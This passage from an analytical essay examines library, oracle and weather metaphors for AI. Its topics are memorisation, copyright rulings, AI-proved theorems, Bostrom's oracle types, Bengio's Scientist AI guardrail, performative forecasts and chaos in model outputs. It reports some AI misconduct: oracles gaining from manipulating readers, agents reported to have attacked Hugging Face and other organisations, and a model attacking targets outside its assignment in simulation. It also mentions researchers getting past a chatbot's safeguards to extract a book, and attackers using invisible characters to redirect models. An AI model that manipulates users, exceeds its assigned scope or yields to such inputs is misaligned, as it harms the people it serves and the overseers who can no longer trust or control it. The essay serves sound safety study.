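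Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step. Later steps mix in information from the surrounding words, so the numbers for "bat" differ between a text about cricket and one about caves. They also argue that any set of numbers is open to endless interpretations. But the same seems true of any pattern of firing neurons, so they need to explain why their argument doesn't make human speech meaningless too.

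Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, develops a position in between, that names in a model's output do refer although the model intends nothing. He builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which someone first names a thing and later speakers inherit the reference by intending to use the name as others do. (A person who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not inherited the reference.) Koch thinks a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build models to go on using words as the training text uses them. He adds that a model cannot intend to use a name for anything else. "Marion Starlight" is awkward for his view, since the training text doesn't use that name for Robespierre and so gives the model no such use to continue. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts the underlying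 idea and argues that a word's history doesn't generally determine what it refers to.

A defender of the library view has a simpler reply to the Robespierre case. A program could pick a biography at random and replace the subject's name with an invented one. The result would read much like the account of Marion Starlight, and nobody would credit the program with intentions. This reply doesn't work for the picture, because there is no earlier text whose names could be replaced. The library view therefore seems compatible with the first example, but somewhat harder to defend if models can reliably do the second.

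### Pointing and inferring

Even if all the meaning in an answer comes from human authors, a reader may want to know which ones. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that slogans such as "AI is the new printing press" never specify which property of the press they have in mind. They ask for three coordinates. The site is the human activity in which a technology intervenes, the governing logic is the principle by which it organises that activity, and the mechanism is the physical or computational means. Their two main comparisons come out roughly like this:

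| Technology | Site | Governing logic | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library catalogue | Finding information | Points to a source | Cards with addresses |
| Search engine | Finding information | Points to a source | Ranked links |
| Language model | Finding information | Infers a probable answer | Next-token prediction |
| Encyclopaedia | Summarising a field | Editors' judgement | Entries by named contributors |
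| Language model | Summarising a field | Statistical consensus | Patterns aggregated from the training text |

A catalogue and a search engine work differently, but both lead to a document with an address and an author. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that search engines rank existing documents and leave the user to judge their credibility. A language model has already blended its sources before it produces an answer, so the user cannot trace the answer back to them.

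Qadri and colleagues call this loss of provenance structural, meaning that it follows from the mechanism itself. Identical copies were a structural consequence of the printing press, while the break-up of the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers. Losing provenance matters because people interpret a statement partly by its origin. They read a sentence by Jane Austen differently from a Reddit post on the same theme, but a model can deliver the substance of either in the same smooth prose. Provenance also lets a reader write to the contributor who signed an encyclopaedia entry and tell them they are wrong.

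It is debatable whether the loss is structural. In *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi argue that someone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to individual sources. The technique estimates how much the probability of that output would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more or less in training. But it produces estimated weights spread over many documents, not a shelf number, and hardly anyone outside the developer has the necessary access. Ordinary readers therefore can't trace an output to its sources, whether or not the loss is structural. Qadri and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some of the opacity may come from developers' choices, such as not publishing training data.

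Many chatbots now run a search before they answer. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, separate software finds relevant passages and puts them in the context window, and the model writes its answer from them. Qadri and colleagues think this only partly restores provenance, because the reader still sees a rewritten version of the source. For high-stakes uses, they suggest restricting models to querying and summarising fixed databases that people can audit.

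They are right about the gap, though they may undervalue retrieval, which gives the reader back a document to open. A link doesn't guarantee that the document supports the sentence next to it, or that the rest of the answer came from the retrieved passages. A catalogue card hardly has this problem, since it makes few claims about what is in the book. If ordinary software checks an exact quotation against the original, it fully restores provenance for those words. A reference that the model generates without retrieval restores none, and the book it names may not exist.

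### The blurry JPEG

In a 2023 *New Yorker* article, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of an image's detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang's opening example was a photocopier at a German construction company. To save memory, the machine stored similar-looking patches of a page only once, and its copy of a floor plan gave three rooms of different sizes the same area, 14.13 square metres. The copy was sharp, so nobody could tell by looking at it that it was wrong. Chiang thought that a chatbot's false statements were errors of the same kind.

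Prediction and compression are in fact connected by an exact rule, but the rule describes compression without any loss. Take the earlier example of the capital of Australia. A sender and a receiver who both have the model can divide the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to its three probabilities:

| Next word | Stretch of the line | Bits needed (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0 to 0.80 | 0.32 |
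| Sydney | 0.80 to 0.95 | 2.74 |
| Melbourne | 0.95 to 1 | 4.32 |

To send a word, the sender transmits a number in that word's stretch, and the receiver looks up which stretch contains it. Unlikely words have narrower stretches, which take more digits to specify. For a longer text, the sender divides the chosen stretch again for each new word, and the bits needed for each word add up. The number of bits for a word is its training penalty, −ln p, divided by ln 2. Training a model to predict a text better is therefore equivalent to shortening that text's compressed file.

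The receiver recovers the text perfectly, including any mistakes, but needs both the model and the transmitted number. A chatbot's user has only the model, so the program draws a random number instead and produces a likely text that may or may not be the original. Chiang's metaphor describes this situation well, and Farrell and colleagues adopted it when they called models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data.

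A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.12 trillion bits. If its training data contains 15 trillion tokens, it has about 0.07 bits for each token. Even good compression of English needs more than one bit per token, so the model cannot store most of the text word for word. But unlike a JPEG, which is blurry more or less all over, models do keep some passages exactly.

### How much of a book a model reproduces

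Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book a model has memorised in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A passage counted as memorised if that probability was above one half. This is a strict test, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 0.986 on average. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13 per cent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

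Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, with mixed results. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), gave four of them the opening of a Harry Potter book and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the book almost word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent after the researchers got round its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 produced 4 per cent and then refused to continue. So "blurry" is the wrong word for how at least some models stored this book, though all four models are now old and few books are as widely copied online.

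### Learning, containing and copying in court

Copyright law gives these metaphors practical consequences, because learning from a book is legal and copying it often isn't. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, the main American exception to copyright. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well. The writers who sued had not claimed that Anthropic's chatbot gave its users copies of their books. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent collection, which the ruling calls a central library, and Alsup did not excuse that. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books.

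Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected the schoolchildren comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He pointed out that teaching children to write does not give one person a product that can generate countless competing works. He thought damage to the market for books would often defeat a fair-use defence, but ruled for Meta because these authors had offered too little evidence of it. Attempts to make Llama reproduce their books had produced no more than about 50 words. That fits the 0.13 per cent that Cooper and colleagues measured for Kadrey's novel, but the owner of the Harry Potter copyright could have presented very different evidence.

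In November 2025 two European courts disagreed on whether a model contains the works it learned from. In *Getty v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its parameters did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on whether the model was an infringing copy. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court considered nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced when given simple prompts. It held that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters, that this counted as reproduction, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover it. That judgment was also open to appeal.

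The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, but the measurements suggest that both findings could be correct on the facts of each case, since the same model can contain nearly all of one book and almost nothing of another. A general ruling that models do or don't contain their training data would be wrong about many of the works involved. The conflict behind these cases is much older than AI. Farrell and colleagues observe that every cultural technology creates conflict between the producers and distributors of information, because distributors profit from getting it cheaply.

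### New theorems

A library can help someone make a discovery, but it doesn't make any itself. Supporters of the metaphor differ over how strictly this applies to models. Lederman and Mahowald define a cultural technology as one that is not responsible for new ideas, while Farrell and colleagues expect models to reveal connections between texts that no individual has noticed. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can help generate hypotheses but can only transmit knowledge that people have already justified. A new hypothesis becomes knowledge when people can explain the reasons for it.

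Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof is either valid or not. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that records their status. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that his site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which was useful in the way a good librarian's work is.

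Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, about when one product of factorials divides another. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a small, simple program check every step. The number of such results has grown quickly since then. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and the company warns that the others may contain errors.

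A Lean check establishes that a proof is valid, but people still have to check whether the result is new, as the episode with the ten problems shows, and whether the Lean statement matches the question a mathematician originally asked. For most of the 722 manuscripts, that will take time. Still, a single result that passes all three checks is enough to refute the strict claim that models only transmit, because the training text contained no proof of it to pass on.

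Even if such proofs recombine known techniques, so do most human proofs, and nobody concludes that mathematicians are libraries. A better defence of the library metaphor is that the discovery belongs to a larger system, including the people who chose the problem and the program that checked the proof. That is a fair description of problem 728, but the model contributed to the proof itself, which a card catalogue could not have done. Checking proofs in Lean also counts against the idea that a result becomes knowledge only when people can explain it, because someone who trusts the checker can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

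## The oracle: AI as a source of answers

A library leads its users to other people's writing, whereas an oracle gives them an answer. Someone who calls an AI system an oracle therefore makes no claim about who wrote the material it learned from. The metaphor's meaning depends on which oracle they have in mind. People who consulted the oracle at Delphi in ancient Greece had to interpret what they heard. The oracle that the mathematician Alan Turing imagined in 1939 is a device that is always right, by definition. The oracle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 is a type of AI that only answers questions, though it may be wrong, or even hostile.

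### Delphi, Turing and Bostrom

The Greek historian Herodotus describes the best-known consultation at Delphi in his *Histories* (translated in 1920). Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, asked Delphi and another oracle whether to make war on Persia. Both answered that he would destroy a great empire, and advised him to make allies of the strongest Greeks. Croesus attacked and lost his own empire. When he complained, according to Herodotus, the priestess replied that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. But the advice to find allies suggested that the empire was Persia, since Croesus would hardly have needed allies to destroy Lydia.

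Croesus misread a true but ambiguous answer from the oracle at Delphi, and one more question would have exposed his mistake. When a chatbot goes wrong, its answer is usually clear but false, as when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Asking what it meant won't help, but asking the same question again may, because the chatbot can give a different answer.

Turing's oracle belongs to the theory of computation. His work of 1936 implies that no program can decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Three years later he imagined a machine that works mechanically until it reaches a question of this sort, then gets the answer from an oracle in a single step. Mathematicians use the idea to work out what else they could solve if they had the answers to one insoluble problem. They don't need to know how the oracle works, and nobody could build one. The essay *Alan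 Turing* stresses that the oracle is infinitely more powerful than any modern computer.

Turing's oracle answers only one kind of question but is always right, whereas a chatbot answers almost any kind and is sometimes wrong. This difference matters more when a procedure depends on many answers. If each answer has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 answers are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With Turing's oracle, every answer would be right no matter how many the procedure used.

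Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns the control of AI systems far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists four types:

| Type | What it does | Simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, perhaps towards long-term goals | Automated trading system |
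| Tool | Does a job without pursuing goals | Spellchecker |

The calculator is Bostrom's own example, and a member of the reading group suggested the robot and the trading system. The types overlap, since an oracle could be a tool or an agent with goals whose makers let it only answer questions. Bostrom also thought each type could more or less do the work of the others. A genie ordered to write a plan and stop is acting as an oracle, and a person who carries out an oracle's plans gets much of what a genie would have provided. The types differ mainly in how people try to control them.

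Ten years after the book came out, a retrospective in Quillette (2024) applied these labels to products. It classed ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's custom GPTs, which could take some actions, as genies. A reader who accepts the oracle label will expect ChatGPT to be harmless unless someone acts on what it writes.

### Trusting the answer

Some scientists hope for a system they could trust almost as mathematicians trust Turing's oracle. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviews what researchers have written about using AI and identifies four roles they want it to fill. An Oracle would search, evaluate and summarise the literature, and suggest hypotheses. A Surrogate would supply data in place of human participants or other sources, a Quant would analyse data too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter would assess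 papers and predict which findings will replicate. The Oracle appeals to scientists because nobody can keep up with everything their field publishes. They also hope a machine would be less likely than a person to pick papers that suit a favourite hypothesis.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett think scientists are especially likely to trust such a system too much. In experiments, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it required deliberation, when they wanted to avoid human bias, and when the work was heavy or difficult. Research often fits all these descriptions. People also prefer simple, broad explanations, which a short summary of a whole literature offers, but an explanation can feel satisfying without providing much understanding.

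Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that could result. In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. In an illusion of objectivity, they believe a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although it reflects the views of its developers and those in its training data.

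Good evidence shows that people overestimate how deeply they understand things. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. Other studies found that people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and that students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. None of these experiments tested scientists who had an Oracle to consult, so it is a prediction that those scientists would also overestimate their understanding.

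The other two illusions would affect whole fields. Messeri and Crockett compare the risk to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves a farm vulnerable to pests. They have a plausible precedent in the social sciences, where questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour when online studies became popular. But they do not show that AI has already narrowed the range of hypotheses, and an Oracle that finds a relevant paper in a distant discipline could widen it.

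They think better models won't cure these illusions. That seems right for the illusion of explanatory depth, even in the most extreme case. A mathematician with Turing's oracle could learn that a program never stops and still not know why.

Better models would reduce a more ordinary danger, that people rely on wrong answers. How much harm this does depends on whether people can tell which answers to doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers 90 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and that a user who rejects its answer and works out their own is right 70 per cent of the time.

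| What the user does | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 90% |
| Rejects one answer in five at random | 86% |
| Rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones | 91.5% |

General scepticism makes this user worse off, because doubt helps only when it falls mainly on the wrong answers. Fluent writing makes that difficult. A chatbot's sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital reads as smoothly as one naming Canberra. People also can't safely judge an answer by how much they like it, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better.

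A second opinion from another model may not help much either. Croesus was very pleased when the two oracles he consulted gave the same answer. But the models Taubenfeld and colleagues tested mostly agreed with one another, even on dilemmas that divided people. Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### The case for a system that only answers

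Bostrom's oracle raises a different hope, that people could use a very capable AI safely if it did nothing but answer questions. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI system can escape human control only if it is intelligent, can affect the world and has goals.
2. A system that only answers questions can affect the world only through its answers.
3. Developers can build such a system without giving it goals.
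4. People read an answer before they act on it, so they can reject a dangerous one.
5. Answers provide many of the benefits that people want from AI, including help with science, so doing without agents would cost relatively little.

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods that current models use, defends a modern version of this argument with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control. Because agency comes in degrees, they propose both removing goals and restricting affordances, in case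 one measure fails.

Bengio and colleagues define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat has no goal in this sense, but it acquires one if its developers artificially give "cat" twice the weight of "dog". Bengio and colleagues say that a base model has no goals by this definition, and that post-training typically supplies them.

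They call their proposed system Scientist AI. One part, the world model, generates theories that might explain the available data. The other part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability that Y is correct. It does this by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

A theory's weight, P(theory | data), depends on how well it accounts for the data and how briefly someone could state it. In the standard version of this rule, each extra bit of length halves the weight.

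Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One implies a 90 per cent chance that some action will cause harm. The other implies a 1 per cent chance and is three bits shorter, so it gets 2³ = 8 times the weight. The estimated risk is (0.90 + 8 × 0.01)/9, or about 11 per cent. A system that adopted only the leading theory would have put the risk at 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues want to use such averaged estimates as a guardrail on other AI systems. Software would block an agent's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm was above some limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, it would block this action using the averaged estimate but allow it using the overconfident one.

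Scientist AI would also treat its training text differently from a language model, which learns how likely people are to write, for example, that AI will never surpass humans. Scientist AI would take that sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate how likely it is to be true. If this worked, it would address an important weakness of chatbots as oracles, but in 2025 it was still a research plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had used the methods for finding theories only on short theories in particular fields, and had not yet shown that these methods could scale up. They also acknowledge that only a perfectly trained system would be certain to give the one correct probability for each question, and that a real one would only approximate it.

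Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, disputes the idea that a system can answer questions without having goals. In a passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, he argues that a system needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to plan what to learn and pick one answer out of a vast number. Even glancing at a watch and saying that it is 7.30 involves goals, because the person has bought an accurate watch, learned to turn their head and wanted to answer the question.

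Bengio and colleagues accept that learning and reasoning are searches for good solutions, but they mean a search for the correct probability, which they believe can succeed without any preference about how the world turns out. This is easier to believe of a system that works from a fixed collection of data than of one that decides which websites to visit or which experiments to run. A system that makes those decisions is already acting on the world to improve its answer.

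### Forecasts that make themselves true

People can reject a dangerous answer only if they can recognise it as dangerous. Forecasts are a good test of this because publishing one can change what happens. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes itself come true. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) recounts his example of a financially sound bank that fails because of a false rumour that it is insolvent.

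*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes an imaginary newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simple version with invented figures, the AI forecasts the percentage of depositors who will withdraw their money. Ninety per cent of them withdraw if the published forecast is above 50 per cent, and 5 per cent withdraw otherwise.

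| Published forecast | Depositors who withdraw | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 30% | 5% | 25 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent are both perfectly accurate, but the bank survives only one of them. If the newspaper asks only for accuracy, the AI has no reason to choose the forecast that saves the bank. If its forecast causes a run, nobody could tell that from its excellent record.

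Some scoring methods break the tie, but not necessarily in the depositors' favour. Suppose the developer applies the penalty used to train language models, −ln p, to each depositor's decision. This method favours whichever outcome is easier to predict. The average penalty is 0.20 when the AI forecasts 5 per cent and 0.33 when it forecasts 90, so the AI scores better with the lower forecast. But if a forecast of 99 per cent made 99 per cent of depositors withdraw, the average penalty would be only 0.06, and the AI would score best by causing the panic.

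The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public forecast can be accurate. *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents their answer using a function R, where R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows if someone publishes the forecast ŷ. A forecast is accurate if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If forecasts and outcomes both range from 0 to 1, the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal, and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

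There may be no accurate forecast if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden jump in withdrawals. Suppose that a forecast above 50 per cent leads the central bank to step in, which reassures most depositors, and only 5 per cent withdraw. If the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, the central bank does not help, and 90 per cent withdraw. Every forecast the newspaper could publish would then be wrong.

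Even when a forecast influences the outcome, there may be only one accurate forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a case in which the forecast ŷ pulls the probability of an event part of the way towards itself, to αŷ + (1 − α)p, where p is what the probability would have been anyway. If p is 5 per cent and α is one half, a forecast of 90 per cent leads to a probability of 47.5 per cent, and only a forecast of 5 per cent is accurate. Two forecasts can both be accurate only if people react more strongly, so that somewhere a change in the forecast changes the probability by at least as much.

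Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would have reason to manipulate their users through their answers. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which chooses each answer as if nobody will read it. To train one, software hides some of the answers, waits to see what happens and scores only those. The system gets no reward for answers that people read, so it has nothing to gain by influencing its readers. In the bank example, if 5 per cent of depositors would withdraw without any forecast, the system should answer 5 per cent. They also propose an oracle that can transmit only a little information. Choosing one of eight prepared answers, for instance, would transmit three bits, which leaves little room for persuasion.

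Hidden scoring is well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can give readers a chance to avert a disaster. It is less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen after it is published. Bengio and colleagues use a related idea, in which Scientist AI makes predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. None of these designs stops a person from using an accurate answer to cause harm.

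Training a base model gives it no incentive to make its predictions come true, because the text it predicts already exists. Post-training on users' reactions, as in OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o, can create a mild form of that incentive. The model can then improve its score by changing how users feel, whether or not its answers are correct.

### Why people turn oracles into agents

People might not be satisfied with even a safe oracle, because someone who asks how to fix a software bug generally wants the bug fixed. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking what an agent would do next to reach a goal, having other software do it, reporting the result and asking again. Developers turn language models into agents with much the same loop. "Oracle" therefore describes a restriction on how people use a model, and whoever controls the surrounding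 software can remove that restriction.

Competition gives them a reason to do so. A person who approves every step costs money and slows the work, so a company whose AI acts alone can undercut one that keeps people involved. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars. They do not expect technical safeguards to be enough without laws and treaties. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. Their plan therefore depends on the premise that little is lost by doing without agents, which is probably the weakest of the five.

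Bostrom also worried that even an oracle that works exactly as intended serves whoever is asking the questions, and that person may want something terrible. This is partly why he thought it less obvious than it seems which of his types of AI is safest.

Developers now also deploy the models behind chatbots as agents, so Quillette's description of ChatGPT as an oracle is out of date. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the company's agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency also reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models. According to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute reported in September that, in simulation, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment. Someone who thinks of these systems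 as oracles will worry about bad advice but may not ask which accounts and files the software can reach.

### The people who run the temple

The oracle metaphor accurately describes the user's position. People rely on chatbots for answers they can't check, and not even the developers can fully explain how a model arrived at one. The bank example also shows how much effect a single published answer can have when many people believe it.

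But many of the stories behind Delphi's reputation are anecdotes, and nobody recorded how often its answers were wrong. A developer can measure a model's error rate by asking it thousands of questions with known answers, and can publish the results for each subject. Croesus tried something similar before asking about Persia. He asked several oracles what he was doing on a particular day, and the priestess at Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. The answer was hard to guess, but he asked only one question, and it had nothing to do with war.

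The oracle metaphor also draws attention away from the model's owner. The priestess spoke for the god Apollo, but people ran the temple and profited from it. Croesus gave every citizen of Delphi two gold coins, and in return the Delphians let him consult the oracle before anyone else and without a fee. A company likewise decides who may use its model, at what price, what the model should refuse, and which answers to reward in post-training. Users find these decisions even harder to notice when an answer comes with no indication of its origin.

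According to Herodotus, the priestess told Croesus after the war that he had only himself to blame, and he agreed. Companies give sensible advice when they tell users to check a chatbot's important answers, but many of those users asked because they had no other way to find out.

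## The weather system: AI as an unpredictable process, a simulation or a natural force

People who compare AI to the weather may mean that nobody can predict what AI will do, that it only simulates thought, as a computer simulates a storm, or that it is coming whether or not anyone wants it. These claims depend on different features of weather, so someone can accept one and reject the other two.

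### How a small error grows

In the standard equations of the atmosphere, the same starting state should always lead to the same weather. Forecasts go wrong partly because nobody knows the starting state exactly, and small errors grow. Suppose an error begins at one millionth of its maximum size and doubles at every step. After 10 steps it is about a thousandth of that maximum, but after 20 it has reached it, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would gain only 10 more steps.

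A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they grow. A difference of size d becomes roughly d·e^(λt) after t steps, so it grows if λ is positive. If the difference doubles at every step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, recounts a point the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in a 1972 talk about butterflies and tornadoes. Errors in the position and strength of a large weather system double in about three days, errors in its clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Each time a computer model's grid is made finer, the forecast therefore improves by less than it did the time before. If a model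 forecasts well for 7 days, the first halving of its grid spacing adds 3.5 days, and each later halving adds half as much as the last, no number of halvings would extend the forecast beyond 14 days. Nobody has proved that the equations governing the atmosphere have such a limit.

### Random numbers and rounding errors

Much of a chatbot's everyday unpredictability comes from sampling tokens at random, not from chaos. Developers can switch off this sampling by making the program always take the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. If a tiny change still leads to a different text with greedy decoding, random sampling isn't the reason.

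In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied a small model that writes out its reasoning. They left the words of the prompt unchanged but slightly altered the numbers that represent them inside the model. In about 90 per cent of cases, the altered run began with the same text as the original. During that stretch the runs differed only in their internal numbers, and the difference sometimes shrank. Eventually it changed which token was most likely, and the two texts then quickly diverged.

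A small change to a prompt can change the next token when two tokens are almost tied. If "so" has a probability of 0.4001 and "then" has 0.4000, a change of two ten-thousandths can reverse their order, but it would not if the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05. Once two runs produce different words, each continues from a different text. The runs diverge only if the altered prompt stays within the model's context until it changes a token. Jaca and colleagues limited how much of the preceding text the model could use. For a range of limits, the altered prompt dropped out of the context before it had changed any token, and the texts never diverged.

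Jaca and colleagues call these results signs of chaos. But they tested only one model in this part of their study, and they could not obtain a reliable value of λ because the texts separated in jumps instead of smoothly. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review with some new experiments, Farid (2026) says nobody has measured λ for ordinary generated text.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a positive Lyapunov exponent (λ), though for a modified system. Instead of choosing one token at each step, the program fed a blend of the possible tokens back into a small model. In one run λ was 0.091, which means a small error doubled about every 7.6 steps. Although the numbers were chaotic, the text was predictable, because the most likely token followed the same seven-token cycle throughout the run.

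In ordinary use, the small change often comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on the hardware or on how many requests a machine is handling. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and Zhou, 2026) compared two common 16-bit number formats on identical hardware with sampling off. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the test. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found that changing how the software grouped its calculations altered 60 to 69 per cent of outputs within 128 tokens.

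Rounding can change a model's answer as well as its wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models with sampling turned off on 12 combinations of hardware and workload. The standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition was up to 9 per cent, or roughly three problems. The variation almost disappeared with more precise, 32-bit numbers.

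Weather forecasters can never observe the whole atmosphere, so they never know its exact starting state. A language model's starting state is a file of parameters and a prompt, and its operator has exact copies of both. If the software performs the same operations on them in the same order, it will produce the same text every time.

### A typo in the question

Users are more likely to introduce a typo than a rounding error. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered standard test questions with typos, stray characters, extra context and paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. The figures below show the percentage fall in accuracy for the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

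| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Even a single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63 per cent of cases. This matters to anyone who chooses a model because it scored one point higher than another.

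Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. That seems right for typos, but Llama 3.1 8B lost far more accuracy than the commercial models when the researchers added stray characters or context. Some earlier models were also extremely sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, but that was the largest gap anyone found, whereas the figures in the table are averages.

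None of this is chaos, because in a chaotic system almost any small error eventually grows as large as the system's normal variation, while a typo leaves most of a model's answers unchanged. A typo also isn't always a small change for the model, since it can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens.

In an essay, a programmer who blogs as aphyr calls models chaotic but admits that only some of the papers behind the claim try to measure Lyapunov exponents. The essay's main warning doesn't depend on the term. An attacker can search for a change to a model's input that people won't notice, such as invisible characters in a file, and that makes the model do something harmful. Nobody can search in the same way for a small disturbance in the air that will cause a tornado.

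### Loops and familiar endings

Some long outputs become easier to predict as they go on. At low sampling temperatures, a model may get stuck repeating a phrase, and Farid shows that its chance of escaping the loop follows the same kind of formula as a randomly jolted particle's chance of escaping from a well.

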